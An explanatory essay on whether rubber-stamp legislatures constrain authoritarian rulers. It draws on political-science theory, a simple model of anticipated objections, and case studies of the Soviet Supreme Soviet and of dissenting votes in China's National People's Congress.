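# Do rubber-stamp legislatures constrain authoritarian rulers, and what does the answer say about near-unanimous approval of AI decisions?

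## What a rubber-stamp legislature is and what counts as constraint

A rubber-stamp legislature has the formal power to reject proposals but almost never does. The phrase came into use around the 1930s. Writers have since applied it to the Supreme Soviet of the USSR, China's National People's Congress, North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly and many others, usually to dismiss them. Most are in authoritarian states, where rulers do not depend on free elections and legislators tend to owe their seats to the people whose bills they vote on.

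Almost every country has a legislature, as Wiebrecht notes in *The Black Box of Authoritarian Legislatures*. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) found that 78 percent of authoritarian regimes had one during the Cold War and 92 percent afterwards. In *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes*, Williamson and Magaloni (2020) used country experts' ratings to study authoritarian regimes with a working legislature between 1946 and 2010. In more than 80 percent of the years covered, a bill needed the legislature's vote to become law, and in more than 90 percent governments "always" or "usually" respected the voting rules. But few of these legislatures had strong committees that shaped policy, and fewer than a third had paid staff with policy expertise.

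It is not obvious why a dictator would keep a legislature he controls. An old answer, given by Blondel (2006) in *Evaluando el poder efectivo de los Congresos*, is that rulers keep legislatures they could abolish because a modern regime apparently cannot look legitimate without one. Gandhi (2008), in *Political Institutions under Dictatorship*, finds this incomplete. If a legislature improved appearances and had no drawbacks, every dictator should have one, yet Idi Amin in Uganda and Augusto Pinochet in Chile banned theirs, and King Hussein of Jordan closed and reopened his parliament four times. Other dictators do keep one, which they should not do if legislatures were a serious danger to them.

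In *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'*, Ben Noble (2015), a political scientist who studies Russia, defines a rubber-stamp legislature in a way that can be tested. In this ideal type, the executive writes the bills and legislators do as it wishes, so every executive bill should become law quickly and without amendment. Legislators lack the autonomy to change bills because no free election gives them a political base of their own.

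The point about speed goes back to Jean Blondel, who tried to compare legislatures by how much resistance bills meet. In *Legislative Behaviour* (1970), he called this resistance viscosity. In a very compliant legislature, he wrote, "bills do not merely pass, they pass very easily", and the signs of ease are short debates with few speakers. He worked with bills from Britain, France, India, Ireland and Sweden, so the test is not specific to dictatorships.

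Few real assemblies match the ideal type exactly. Noble plots the approval rate (here the share of executive bills that became law) for 92 country-years in 14 authoritarian regimes, using data assembled by the political scientist Sebastian Saiegh. The rates run from about 70 to 100 percent, but Saiegh warned that rulers who win every time may not bother to publish their results. Noble also found that the Russian figure for the late 1990s, 84 percent, covered only presidential bills that the lower house had considered.

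Approval rates describe what an assembly does with the proposals it gets. Constraint is the difference between what a proposer would have done alone and what it does because another body must approve. In *Legislatures and Legislative Politics without Democracy*, Gandhi, Noble and Svolik (2020) similarly ask whether outcomes in dictatorships would differ without legislatures. The subject is hard mostly because any answer requires a comparison with something that did not happen.

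### Three theories of why rulers keep them

Co-optation means winning over possible opponents by giving them seats, benefits or policy concessions. In Gandhi's version, a dictator has to prevent rebellion and also needs people to work and invest, because his income depends on it. How much he must concede depends on how strong the opposition is and whether he has other income, such as from oil exports. Some opponents settle for a share of the spoils. Others want different policies, and a legislature gives them and the regime a regular place to bargain. This theory predicts a limited constraint on the ruler, because he accepts policies he would not have chosen. The usual objection, which Noble reports from the political scientists Carles Boix and Milan Svolik, is that nobody has explained why the bargaining needs a legislature. If the ruler would make the same concessions in private talks,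 the threat of unrest constrains him and the legislature adds little.

According to information theory, a ruler who holds no free elections and punishes critics will have trouble finding out what people are angry about, and legislators can tell him. In the most developed version, which Noble takes from Rory Truex's work on China, legislators pass on citizens' grievances, keep away from political reform and stay loyal. The ruler may well change a bill after hearing from them, but he does so because he has learned something, and he remains free to ignore the next complaint. The theory therefore predicts no constraint on him. If he uses the complaints against his ministries, though, the legislature could easily constrain them.

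Power-sharing is an arrangement that lets a ruler's allies check whether he keeps his promises to them. These allies, who might be generals, party bosses or rich families, worry that the ruler will secretly take a little more than his agreed share each year until they are too weak to object. *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik 2013) argues that parties, legislatures and advisory councils ease this problem because allies who meet the ruler regularly can watch him. But the arrangement holds only while the allies could credibly rebel. Without that threat, the institutions do nothing or break down.

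Of the three, this theory makes the strongest claim about the ruler himself, but its supporters disagree about whether the constraint comes from a legislature. Magaloni (2008) doubts that it does. She argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that legislators answer to whoever appoints them, so a ruler who wants his promises believed does better to give a party control over appointments. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that an institution constrains a leader only when it gives other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him. Bonvecchi and Simison (2026) are more hopeful about legislatures. They argue in *Lawmaking under Authoritarianism* that when the factions inside a regime balance one another, assemblies reject a significant share of executive bills and can block policies the dictator wants. When the factions are unbalanced,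 assemblies may amend bills but seldom reject them.

The Loop's more sceptical essay, *Political institutions in authoritarian regimes may look democratic*, argues that these institutions serve the ruler by making coups less likely, and so are the opposite of an external constraint. This contrast between serving the ruler and constraining him seems too sharp. On Boix and Svolik's account, an institution makes coups less likely because it constrains the ruler. Allies who can catch him cheating have less reason to strike first, and he may accept some limits in return for a longer time in office.

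Power-sharing theory is also hard to test on legislation because the ruler's promises to his allies may concern posts and money. Real pressure from those allies could make him keep every promise while all his bills passed unchanged. Truex, whom Noble cites, concluded that the theory makes no clear prediction about influence over policy. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) reports limited empirical support even for the theory's better-known claim that legislatures help autocracies last.

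### What a unanimous vote leaves open

Suppose a ruler wants to raise a tax from 20 to 40, and the tax stays at 20 if his bill fails. If he knows the assembly would accept at most 30, he proposes 30, and the bill passes unanimously. If the assembly would accept anything, he proposes 40, and that bill also passes unanimously. The approval rate is 100 percent in both cases, whether one counts the share of bills passed or the share of votes in favour. But only the first assembly constrained him, by keeping the tax 10 lower than he wanted.

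More generally, let *r* be the tax the ruler wants and *m* the highest tax the assembly will accept, with both above the present tax. The ruler proposes whichever is smaller. The size of the constraint is *r* − *m* if *m* is below *r*, and zero otherwise. The voting record contains neither number. The same assembly can also constrain one ruler and not another, since a limit of 45 doesn't affect a ruler who wants 40 but makes one who wants 60 propose a quarter less than he wants.

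The ruler who drops from 40 to 30 is responding to an anticipated objection, one the proposer expects and avoids by changing or withdrawing the proposal before any vote. Anticipated objections are an old difficulty in the study of power. *Legislative Behaviour* compares a similar problem to "non-decisions", a term from the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz for issues that powerful people keep from coming up for decision. Formal models of lawmaking often include such anticipation. Noble, following Saiegh, points to several in which the proposer never loses a vote because he knows what will pass and asks for no more.

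Saiegh argues that rulers lose votes because they misjudge their support. In the tax example, suppose the ruler is unsure whether the assembly's limit is 30 or 40, and puts the chance of 40 at *p*. Proposing 30 is safe. Proposing 40 gets him 40 with probability *p* and leaves him with 20 otherwise, which averages 20 + 20*p*. If he cares only about the average, he proposes 40 when *p* is above one half, and he loses if the limit turns out to be 30. So a defeat is evidence of a ruler's mistake at least as much as of an assembly's strength, and an assembly whose limits he knows perfectly could constrain him on every bill without voting one down.

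Unanimity is not a sign of hidden power, because an assembly that would accept anything produces the same votes, and so does one whose members sincerely want a tax of 40. Someone who claims that a legislature held a ruler back has to find evidence that he first wanted 40, perhaps in an early draft, the minutes of a meeting or the memory of an official who was there. They also have to show that the legislature caused the cut, since the ruler might have settled for 30 because he feared riots or because his finance minister persuaded him. Without such evidence, the claim of hidden influence is nearly worthless because it is compatible with every possible voting record.

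### Other traces of constraint

Blondel thought that one could measure a legislature's real power, but only through careful study of its work over a long period. He suggested looking at its part in starting legislation, in changing or rejecting government proposals, in overseeing the administration and in bringing new ideas onto the agenda. For assemblies that almost never reject anything, the traces most worth looking for are these:

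- Altered text. If drafts survive, one can compare them with the final law and see how large the change was as well as whether there was one. Proposed amendments are poor evidence by themselves. In 1957 members of the Cortes, the assembly under the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, proposed 44 amendments to a bill on tax and spending rules. Franco rejected most of them and the bill became law essentially as the government wrote it, as Bonvecchi and Simison (2026) recount in *Legislating with the autocrat?*
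- Delay. Legislators can sit on a bill they dislike, but so can other people. Noble traced a delay of nearly four years in a Russian treason bill to the president's own staff.
- Withdrawn bills. A proposer may pull a bill because it expects to lose. It may also have changed its mind, or found another route to the same law. Britain's Banking (No. 2) Bill counts as a failure, although an identical bill passed. Noble compares treating every failed bill as a defeat to treating every death as a murder.
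- Dissent votes, that is, votes against or abstentions in an assembly where passage is not in doubt. These show that some members were unhappy and willing to let it be known. They change nothing about the bill at hand, and amount to constraint only if the proposer dislikes the embarrassment enough to write a different bill next time.
- Decisions routed around the assembly. A ruler who expects a refusal may act by decree.

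The last of these is particularly easy to misread. *What do legislatures in authoritarian regimes do?* (Jensen 2012) collects short answers from ten specialists, two of whom describe rulers who could make rules without a vote. Thomas Remington writes that Boris Yeltsin, facing a Russian legislature full of his opponents in the 1990s, sometimes bypassed it by decree and sometimes compromised. The decrees suggest that the legislature would have refused but could not stop him on those matters. Indonesia under Suharto also had presidential decrees, but its assembly passed whatever the government proposed. Thomas Pepinsky recounts a common joke that a legislator's job was to "show up, sit down, shut up, get paid". A decree there is therefore no sign that anyone expected the assembly to object.

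### The ruler and the ministries

The tax example has so far assumed a single author. In most governments, though, a ministry writes the bill, and it may want something different from the ruler. Suppose the finance ministry wants a tax of 40 and the ruler wants 30. The ministry sends the assembly a bill at 40, legislators who follow the ruler's wishes cut it to 30, and it passes. A researcher comparing the draft with the law would find a change of 10. The assembly has constrained the ministries, the officials who draft bills beneath the top leadership, but not the ruler, who is better off for having the assembly.

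Rulers have good reason to want this help. Williamson and Magaloni point out that even the dictator with the most personal power lacks the time and expertise to decide everything, so he delegates to officials who have aims of their own. In the studies they review of Russia, China and Vietnam, much of the legislative activity is either a contest among ministries and other powerful officials, who use weaker legislators as proxies, or a way for the leadership to monitor ministries. The legislators themselves have little independent say.

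Noble calls a legislature a "revisionist" rubber stamp when its members obey completely but bills still change, because members of the executive keep arguing with each other after a bill has left the cabinet. Amendments therefore show that a legislature does not fit the ideal type of rubber stamp, in which nothing changes, but they do not show that anyone constrained the ruler. To show that, we also need to know who proposed the bill and who wanted it changed.

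The two kinds of constraint are not always easy to separate. In a military junta, an officer who runs a ministry may also be one of the few people able to remove the president. If he uses the assembly to scale back a bill the president wanted, he has constrained the ruler, even though he is formally a subordinate.

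## The Soviet Supreme Soviet, 1938 to 1989

The Supreme Soviet of the USSR was very nearly a pure rubber stamp. Joseph Stalin's constitution of 1936 made it the highest body of the Soviet state and the only one with the power to pass laws. It had two equal chambers, the Council of the Union and the Council of Nationalities, and first met in January 1938. By the late 1960s it had 1,517 deputies, who came to Moscow twice a year for sessions of three days to a week. Little, in *Legislative Authority in the Soviet Political System*, describes a session as mostly speeches and receptions, with an occasional vote. A typical session passed five to ten important laws. Between sessions, the deputies returned to their ordinary jobs and a Presidium of 37 of them issued edicts.

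The Communist Party chose the deputies, but the historian Sablin shows in *Parliaments in the Late Russian Empire, Revolutionary Russia, and the Soviet Union* that party leaders still expected rival candidates in June 1937. The Great Terror, Stalin's campaign of mass arrests and executions, began the next month, and the election that December had one candidate for each seat. A plan in the papers of the party's election commission allotted seats by walk of life, including 300 for model workers and 30 for soldiers. The Politburo, the party's top committee, wanted about 20 percent of deputies to come from outside the party, and 23.9 percent did.

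Party leaders also set the agenda and the list of speakers, and party officials wrote speeches for ordinary deputies. Before each session the party's Central Committee approved everything unanimously, so the deputies voted on matters that a more powerful body had already settled.

Deputies in the Supreme Soviet almost always voted unanimously. Stephen White (1982), in *The Supreme Soviet and Budgetary Politics in the USSR*, found only four exceptions. Three were disagreements over procedure at the first session in 1938, which he attributes to inexperience. The fourth came in 1955, when an elderly deputy abstained, apparently out of shock at the news that the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, was resigning. Sablin finds only one disputed vote in 1938 and no evidence of another until 1988, so his count excludes the abstention. In the 1938 dispute, a party official from Ukraine asked the Council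 of Nationalities to move its evening meetings so that deputies could go to the cinema and the theatre. A colleague called this disrespectful to a chamber that had met to deal with great matters of state, and the majority rejected the proposal.

On either count, nobody voted against a bill for fifty years. At the pace Little describes, with nearly everyone present, the deputies of the 1960s cast roughly 15,000 to 30,000 individual votes in favour of laws each year and none against. These votes are too uniform to be a record of opinion, since even 1,500 sincere supporters of a government would sometimes dislike a clause or misunderstand a question. It seems likelier that the deputies did not think of raising their hands as making a choice, and Sablin treats the votes as a ritual of loyalty.

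Malenkov's fall shows that the real checks on a Soviet leader, even one near the very top, came from his rivals in the party. In August 1953 he told the Supreme Soviet that the economy should shift towards consumer goods. When his colleagues in the party leadership removed him in 1955, they held the speech against him, complaining that it was "reminiscent of a parliamentary declaration" and aimed at easy popularity. Malenkov conceded that he should have got the Central Committee's approval first.

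### Laws and edicts

The Supreme Soviet passed ten to twenty laws a year, very few for a state that ran almost the whole economy. The Presidium issued edicts, ministries and other agencies issued decrees and detailed rules, and the party apparatus drafted or approved the important measures. According to Sablin, in 1948 and 1949 the Supreme Soviet passed the budget, confirmed the Presidium's edicts and discussed no other legislation. The reformed Supreme Soviet that began work in 1989 passed 131 laws in its first five sessions, or about 26 a session.

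The Presidium did not deliberate much either. Its official record shows two full meetings in 1966, four in 1967 and five in 1968, although Little suspects that an inner circle met more often. Kliment Voroshilov complained in 1953, the year he became its chairman, that most members took no part even in formal decisions.

Under Article 32 of the constitution, only the Supreme Soviet could legislate. Stalin had defended this rule in 1936, saying that laws could not be stable while several bodies made them. Yet the Presidium regularly changed existing laws by edict and asked the Supreme Soviet to confirm the changes afterwards. For two decades most Soviet lawyers explained this by treating the Presidium as a kind of executive committee of the Supreme Soviet, acting on its behalf.

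In 1959 a young scholar named Igor Bespaly attacked this explanation, pointing out that the Presidium drew its powers from the constitution and not from any vote of the assembly. He argued that the need to submit some edicts for approval also counted against the usual view, because nobody reserves the right to disown his own acts. But if the Presidium was a separate body, it could not use the assembly's power to make law, and its own list of powers did not include lawmaking. Bespaly's implication that the two bodies might disagree upset his critics most, since in Soviet theory both expressed the single will of the people.

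Little recounts the argument that followed. Defenders of the edicts said that some changes were too urgent to wait for the next session. Critics cited edicts that they said could have waited. In 1968 the Presidium used edicts to define the Russian continental shelf and rename a ministry. In September 1967 it extended benefits for workers in the far north only sixteen days before a session opened. S. S. Kravchuk, a legal scholar, looked at 34 edicts of the Ukrainian Presidium that later became laws and found that twelve had come out within two weeks of a session. For real emergencies, the constitution already let the Presidium declare war or martial law and call the deputies back early. Since edicts took effect at once, the deputies' later approval made no difference to how officials applied them.

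Some critics wanted the Presidium to stop, while others wanted to change the constitution to permit what the Presidium was doing. The second group more or less won, because the new 1977 constitution dropped the rule that only the Supreme Soviet could legislate.

The Supreme Soviet had never refused anything, so fear of losing a vote cannot explain the edicts. Little gives several other reasons. The deputies had to return to their jobs in factories and on farms, which the party presented as a strength, contrasting them with the professional politicians of the West. Members of the Presidium had careers to protect and liked having important work. Little also cites secrecy. Sending a bill to the full assembly and its committees would have exposed drafts to many more people, and the committees might have let groups outside the leadership share information.

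Only the last reason suggests any constraint. If a minister softened a proposal because he did not want 1,500 people reading the original, the assembly would have changed policy without a single vote against. But he had no need to soften anything while he could get an edict instead. Edicts gave the leadership an easy way to avoid the assembly, so hidden influence over the leadership is less likely in the Soviet case.

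### The case for the commissions

White and several other Western scholars of the 1970s and early 1980s thought their colleagues had dismissed the Supreme Soviet too soon. White accepts that its debates were perfunctory and that it had never made a minister resign. But he argues that it had been gaining powers since Stalin's death, and especially since Nikita Khrushchev's fall in 1964, and he quotes another observer who called its comeback "modest" but historically "impressive". His main evidence is the growth of the standing commissions, the permanent committees attached to each chamber.

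Before 1966 each chamber of the Supreme Soviet had four or five standing commissions. By the early 1980s each had sixteen, covering subjects from industry to conservation, according to figures from Minagawa, Hough and Hirai (1984) in *Regional First Secretaries in the Supreme Soviet Standing Commissions*. The share of deputies who sat on one rose from 18 percent to 76 percent. A 1967 law also strengthened deputies' right to leave their jobs on full pay for commission work, which mattered because factory managers disliked losing good workers. Zoya Pukhova, a weaver who sat on the Presidium, complained in the 1960s that her factory released her only for the sessions.

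The commissions' effect on drafts is harder to establish. According to Little, deputies carried out serious investigations for laws on land use and pensions. One deputy said that his commission's findings on pensions had persuaded the party leadership to put the commission's proposals into the five-year plan. If he was right, the commission changed policy, but by persuasion rather than by threatening to withhold a vote. Sablin is much more dismissive. He writes that a department of the Presidium set the commissions' agendas a year ahead, senior officials controlled the proceedings, and ordinary deputies became only generally familiar with the plans and budgets before them. Any amendments came from above. He also notes that in 1968 and 1969 officials in the Central Committee's own apparatus were still proposing to create a working parliament, so they presumably did not think the 1966 reform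 had produced one.

The membership lists help to reconcile these accounts because they show who could have used a commission. The most powerful members were the regional first secretaries, who headed the party in the provinces. From 1974, every first secretary with a seat in the Supreme Soviet sat on either a commission or the Presidium. Minagawa and colleagues looked at 43 of the small groups that prepared the commissions' inspections and found that first secretaries chaired about half. Of the first secretaries on commissions after the 1970 election, 44 percent had served on the same commission in the previous term, compared with 7 percent of the industrial workers. So whatever expertise the commissions built up belonged largely to party officials.

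Minagawa and colleagues think these men could use a commission to press the interests of their regions and to check that ministries were keeping to approved policy. Such checks constrained the ministries, which probably suited the leadership very well. Pressing regional interests could in principle have constrained the leadership too, since a Soviet leader needed the provincial bosses. But nearly three quarters of the bosses in the Russian republic were full members of the Central Committee, which was a better place to bargain, and it is not clear what a seat on the consumer goods commission added.

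### The budget

The budget is the area most likely to show whether the commissions changed government proposals. About 45 percent of the Soviet Union's national output passed through government budgets in the postwar decades, so even small percentage changes would have meant large sums. The finance minister also read out his proposals at the session before the deputies adopted a law, so researchers could compare the draft with the result.

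For each year, White compared the spending that the minister proposed in his speech with the spending in the law that followed the debate. He added up the figures for each term of the Supreme Soviet and calculated the differences in total spending, in each category and in each of the fifteen republics. The minister's figures were less detailed than those in the law, and in 1974 they were too coarse to break down by republic. White checked the method against a fuller set of Soviet figures for 1968 and concluded that it gave a reliable picture of the general trend.

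This test would miss any changes the commissions won before the minister's speech, because the speech would already include them. It also can't show who wanted an increase. If the final figure for Georgia, for example, is higher than the minister's, Georgian deputies might have argued for the increase, or the party leadership might have decided on it beforehand and left the commission to announce it.

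Sablin's evidence favours the second explanation. He traces budget amendments in Stalin's time to the party or the government and finds the same top-down pattern in the later commissions. White, however, cites the memoirs of Arseny Zverev, a long-serving finance minister, who wrote that he and his colleagues "always expected some kind of 'surprises'" from the budget commissions. White introduces this with "for what it is worth", and he is right to be cautious, because a retired minister publishing in Moscow in 1973 had good reason to make the Supreme Soviet look active.

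Zverev and Sablin could both be right. If party leaders thought the finance ministry had been too stingy with a republic, they could have had a budget commission correct it, and the correction would have surprised only the ministry. That would again be a constraint on a ministry. Nothing in the budget evidence suggests that deputies made party leaders spend money in ways they opposed. Deputies could at least make requests in public. White cites reports that officials from Central Asia in 1979 and Georgia in 1980 used the sessions to air economic demands.

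### Petitions and unity

Sablin thinks the Supreme Soviet mattered because it bound Soviet society together from above and told the government what people were complaining about, rather than because of any influence over laws.

Good evidence supports the second claim. In 1982 and the first two months of 1983 the Presidium received 2,200 letters about healthcare alone, and other soviets across the country received more than 152,000. People wrote about bribery, wrong diagnoses, and hospitals without hot water. Officials compiled the complaints into confidential reports, and the Presidium's acting chairman reported that the health ministry and local soviets had dealt with specific cases. The writer Ilya Ehrenburg, a deputy from 1954 to 1966, regarded helping petitioners as a deputy's real job. Most of his petitioners wanted housing or work. He also helped a group of Catholics who were trying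 to build a church despite resistance from local officials.

This fits information theory well, including its prediction that the people held back are officials below the ruler. But none of it depended on the power to reject a bill. A complaints office with no votes could have sorted the same letters, and Ehrenburg could help his petitioners because he was a famous deputy. The letters show that the Supreme Soviet was useful to the government and to some citizens, but they are weak evidence that the need for its approval constrained anyone.

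Integration is harder to judge. Sablin documents the leaders' efforts to promote it. The party kept unofficial quotas, including about 30 percent for women, and its photographers recorded weavers, cosmonauts and poets from every republic raising their hands together. A seat was an honour that brought free travel and access to special shops. The sessions also brought provincial party bosses to Moscow, where they could see the general secretary in person, which may have done more to unite the elite than anything on the agenda. This evidence shows what the leaders intended, but not whether Latvians or Georgians felt more Soviet as a result. The speed with which the republics broke away after 1988 suggests that many did not.

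### October 1988

The long run of unanimous votes ended in October 1988, under Mikhail Gorbachev. The Presidium had issued two edicts that summer. One gave special police units wide powers to keep order at demonstrations, and the other required permission to demonstrate and set fines and jail terms for people who demonstrated without it. The police had been using their new powers for months when the Supreme Soviet met to confirm the edicts.

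Pavel Goryunov, a worker from Tartu in Estonia, spoke for ten minutes against letting Moscow decide when to send in these units. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Drop Automatic Approval of New Laws* reported that 31 deputies then voted against the policing decree, 1,348 voted for it and 24 abstained. The approval rate, here the share of votes cast in favour, was 96 percent. Sablin also counts 31 votes against, but only four abstentions. His figures by chamber show that 25 of the 31 opponents sat in the Council of Nationalities. Thirteen deputies voted against the second decree, and the 1989 budget passed unanimously at the same session.

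The dissenting votes were a negligible constraint. Both decrees passed, and the policing decree had been in force all along. The votes matter more as evidence about the years before. The party had picked these deputies, and voters had elected them in 1984 under the old rules, with one candidate for each seat and an official turnout of 99.99 percent. They had approved everything for four years, so a change of members cannot explain why some began to dissent.

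The rules about dissent had changed. The Central Committee had endorsed democratization in January 1987. Gorbachev had told a party conference in the summer of 1988 that he wanted real debate and disagreement in a reformed assembly, and even the official press had printed suggestions for amending the decrees. On this reading, the earlier unanimity reflected what deputies believed the party would tolerate.

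Another possible explanation is that the question had changed. In 1988 a mass movement for national rights was spreading across Estonia, and Goryunov said he was speaking for his voters. In 1985 he had no such movement behind him or decree to oppose, and he may have been content with the bills he approved.

Both readings are probably partly true, but the evidence for the first is stronger. In October 1987 deputies from Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Georgia and elsewhere openly criticized the government's social, economic and environmental policies, and then everyone voted in favour. In that year at least, deputies could have serious objections and still vote yes. The public views of Pukhova, the weaver from the Presidium, changed considerably. In 1977, by then a factory director, she told the Supreme Soviet that the treatment of women in capitalist countries violated human rights, and cited her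 own career as evidence of the Soviet system's merits. In 1989 she told the reformed Supreme Soviet that Soviet women lacked an equal chance to take part in decisions, and asked for formal quotas.

The 31 votes do not show how many other deputies had doubts. Some of the 1,348 surely wanted firm policing, and some surely voted yes out of habit. The next important vote suggests that the habit was strong. On December 1 the deputies approved Gorbachev's plan to replace their assembly with a new one, with five against and 27 abstaining. They also rejected, by 1,353 votes to 23, a Latvian deputy's amendment that would have required the consent of a republic's deputies for decisions on that republic's status or vital interests.

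The most striking act of defiance that autumn came from the Supreme Soviet of Estonia, another rubber stamp whose members the party had in effect appointed. On November 16 it declared the republic sovereign and put its own laws above those of the USSR. Moscow's Presidium annulled the relevant amendments ten days later, but other republics followed, and their declarations helped to break up the state. Soon after the 1970 elections, Little had written that Soviet leaders feared merely formal participation might one day turn into real power, and that the fear was probably justified. The Estonian members would hardly have acted without pressure from the mass movement outside, but that movement could work through a legislature that the Soviet constitution had already created.

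### The assembly of 1989

Gorbachev's reform created a Congress of People's Deputies with 2,250 seats, which chose a Supreme Soviet of 542 members from its own ranks. The new Supreme Soviet was to sit twice a year, for three or four months at a time. In 1989 it questioned the nominees for ministerial posts and rejected some, which no Soviet assembly had done before.

The members were new, so this was not the old Supreme Soviet finally using its powers. Voters had filled 1,500 of the Congress's seats in March 1989, and most of those contests had more than one candidate, although 399 candidates ran unopposed. Official organizations such as the party and the trade unions filled the other 750. Party officials did especially badly in the cities. The new members also had far more time than their predecessors, and television carried the Congress's debates nationwide.

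Once the old deputies were allowed to disagree, a few dozen did, but the leadership still won every vote. Nominees began to lose within months of the membership changing as well. This suggests that much of the deputies' apparent obedience had come from the party's control over who sat in the Supreme Soviet. It isn't proof, because the whole country was changing quickly and nobody can say how the deputies of 1984 would have treated the same nominees. The government was also unused to having its choices examined, so some of the defeats may have been misjudgements of the kind Saiegh describes.

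The rejections constrained the government directly but Gorbachev only indirectly. At the first meeting of the Congress, the majority elected him chairman of the Supreme Soviet, approved his programme and supported all his other initiatives, which led the historian Yuri Afanasyev, an opposition deputy, to call that majority "aggressively obedient". The Supreme Soviet approved the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, but rejected some of the proposed ministers. It later delayed even his moderate economic reforms, and many people blamed it for the delay.

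## Votes in China's National People's Congress

Delegates to China's National People's Congress (NPC) have often voted no, sometimes by the hundred, whereas Soviet deputies voted yes almost without exception for fifty years. But Changhao Wei, a researcher at Yale Law School who runs the website NPC Observer, says the full congress has rejected "no law, no report, no appointment, nothing" (Table.Briefings, *Changhao Wei*, 2025). Officials announce the counts, so there is a long public record of dissenting votes, which were common for two decades and then nearly vanished.

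### The delegates and what they vote on

The present Congress began its five-year term in March 2023 with 2,977 delegates. They come from 35 electoral units, which include the provincial congresses, the army, Hong Kong and Macau, according to China Daily's *National People's Congress*. The Taiwan delegation consists of mainlanders with supposed Taiwanese ancestry.

Chinese citizens vote directly only for the lowest two of the country's five levels of congress, in townships and counties, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People’s Congresses?* (2025). Each congress from the county level up elects the next, so three other congresses stand between a voter in an ordinary province and a national delegate. The Communist Party controls the whole process. Wei told Table.Briefings that the central leadership chooses the delegates who hold important central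 posts, while provincial authorities pick the others for political loyalty and ability. In the Congress that first met in 2013, 72 percent of delegates were party members, according to *The National People's Congress* (2024). The delegates who took their seats in 2023 included 790 women and 497 workers and farmers, according to Xinhua's *Deputies to 14th NPC broadly representative* (2023).

The delegates meet for a week or two each March. Every year they vote on six reports: the premier's government work report, the development plan, the budget, and the reports of the Standing Committee, the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate (the national prosecution service). They also pass a few major laws, while the Standing Committee passes most of the others. They amend the constitution by a two-thirds majority and fill the top state posts every five years.

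For nearly all these posts, the party nominates one candidate per seat. NPC Observer's *How China Selects Its State Leaders for the Next Five Years* (2023) describes the exception, which is the election of ordinary members of the Standing Committee. In 2018, delegates chose from 172 candidates for 159 seats. The 13 who lost included military anti-corruption chiefs and officials whose careers had included industrial accidents or scandals. Delegates can therefore reject candidates, but only as many as the rules for that election require, and the party had approved everyone on the list.

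Until the late 1980s, delegates usually approved proposals by unanimous consent. The Congress introduced electronic voting in 1990, and each delegate now has three buttons, for yes, no and abstain. Delegates still vote on top posts with paper ballots. At least in 2013, they left the ballot blank to approve a nominee and had to write on it only to object or abstain. The hall has booths at the back for voting in secret, but thousands of seated colleagues can see a delegate get up to use one, which practically reveals that the delegate disagrees.

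### The counts

The approval rates below are the percentage of all votes cast, including abstentions, that were in favour. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because a proposal needs the support of a majority of all delegates to pass.

| Year | Vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Three Gorges Dam | 1,767 | 177 | 664 | 67.8% |
| 2007 | Supreme People's Court report | 2,395 | 359 | 127 | 83.1% |
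| 2009 | Supreme People's Court report | 2,172 | 519 | 192 | 75.3% |
| 2013 | Supreme People's Court report | 2,218 | 605 | 120 | 75.4% |
| 2018 | End of presidential term limits | 2,958 | 2 | 3 | 99.8% |
| 2019 | Supreme People's Court report | 2,725 | 156 | 67 | 92.4% |
| 2023 | Xi Jinping's third term as president | 2,952 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2026 | Supreme People's Court report | 2,703 | 44 | 15 | 97.9% |
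| 2026 | Government work report | 2,759 | 1 | 2 | 99.9% |

Dissent was highest on crime and corruption. The Independent's *Congress protests at China's rising crime* reported that in 1997, 40 percent of delegates did not support the prosecutors' report and a third did not support the court's. Murmuring spread through the hall when the figures appeared on the screen. In March 2001, more than a third of delegates withheld support from both reports.

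Under Hu Jintao, president from 2003 to 2013, the court's report had its lowest approval rate in 2009. The rate was almost the same in 2013, when more delegates voted against the report. Xi had taken over the party by then, but the report covered Hu's last year. The average approval rate for the six reports also fell under Hu and then rose under Xi. The China Project's *Xi Jinping is gaining support from Party elites, the numbers say* (2021) puts it at 91.2 percent in 2007, 85.3 percent in 2013 and 98.5 percent in 2020.

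The votes that mattered most to Xi were close to unanimous. In March 2018 two delegates opposed the constitutional amendment that let him stay president beyond two terms. In 2023 the delegates voted unanimously for his third term, his vice-president and the new head of the legislature. The Japan Times found only one vote against any nominee for a leadership role in the legislature. It was against Li Hongzhong, an official with a reputation for praising Xi lavishly.

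Changhao Wei's (2026) figures for March 2026 look much the same. The prosecutors' report passed by 2,726 votes to 23 with 13 abstentions, or 98.7 percent in favor, and the annual budget report passed by 2,745 to 11 with six abstentions.

Before Xi took power, Cohen, a scholar of Chinese law, had come to think that "rubber stamp" no longer described the Congress. He saw the votes on reports as a modest sign that democracy was growing inside the party and that the legislature might one day be independent of the government and courts it formally supervises. This is a reasonable reading of what the delegates felt free to do, but there is little evidence that anyone had to act differently because of their votes.

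### The Three Gorges vote

In the best-known case of dissent, on April 3, 1992, a third of delegates declined to support a resolution to build the Three Gorges Dam across the Yangtze. Our China Story's *China passed report on construction of Three Gorges Dam* also lists 25 delegates as not voting. Critics of the project called this opposition unprecedented, although in 1989 a proposal to give the city of Shenzhen lawmaking powers had drawn 805 abstentions and passed with 64 percent.

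In *The Comeback of the Three Gorges Dam (1989-1993)*, Shi and Ji (1994), two opponents of the dam, give a detailed account of the session. Jiang Zemin, the party leader, would normally have told party members to vote yes, but this time he did not, so the leadership had chosen to tolerate some of the dissent. But it allowed little debate. Every delegate got a glossy volume in favour of the dam, while each delegation had to share a single set of opposing opinions. Huang Shunxing, a delegate from Taiwan, recalls in Three Gorges Probe's *‘No matter how we vote, we vote in blindness’* (2002) that when he tried to speak against the project, the organizers cut off every microphone except the chairman's.

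Many of the 664 delegates who abstained were probably objecting to this treatment. Qian Guoying, a delegate from Qinghai, said he had no choice but to abstain because he had been asked to vote with too little information. Some delegates who voted yes had the same complaint.

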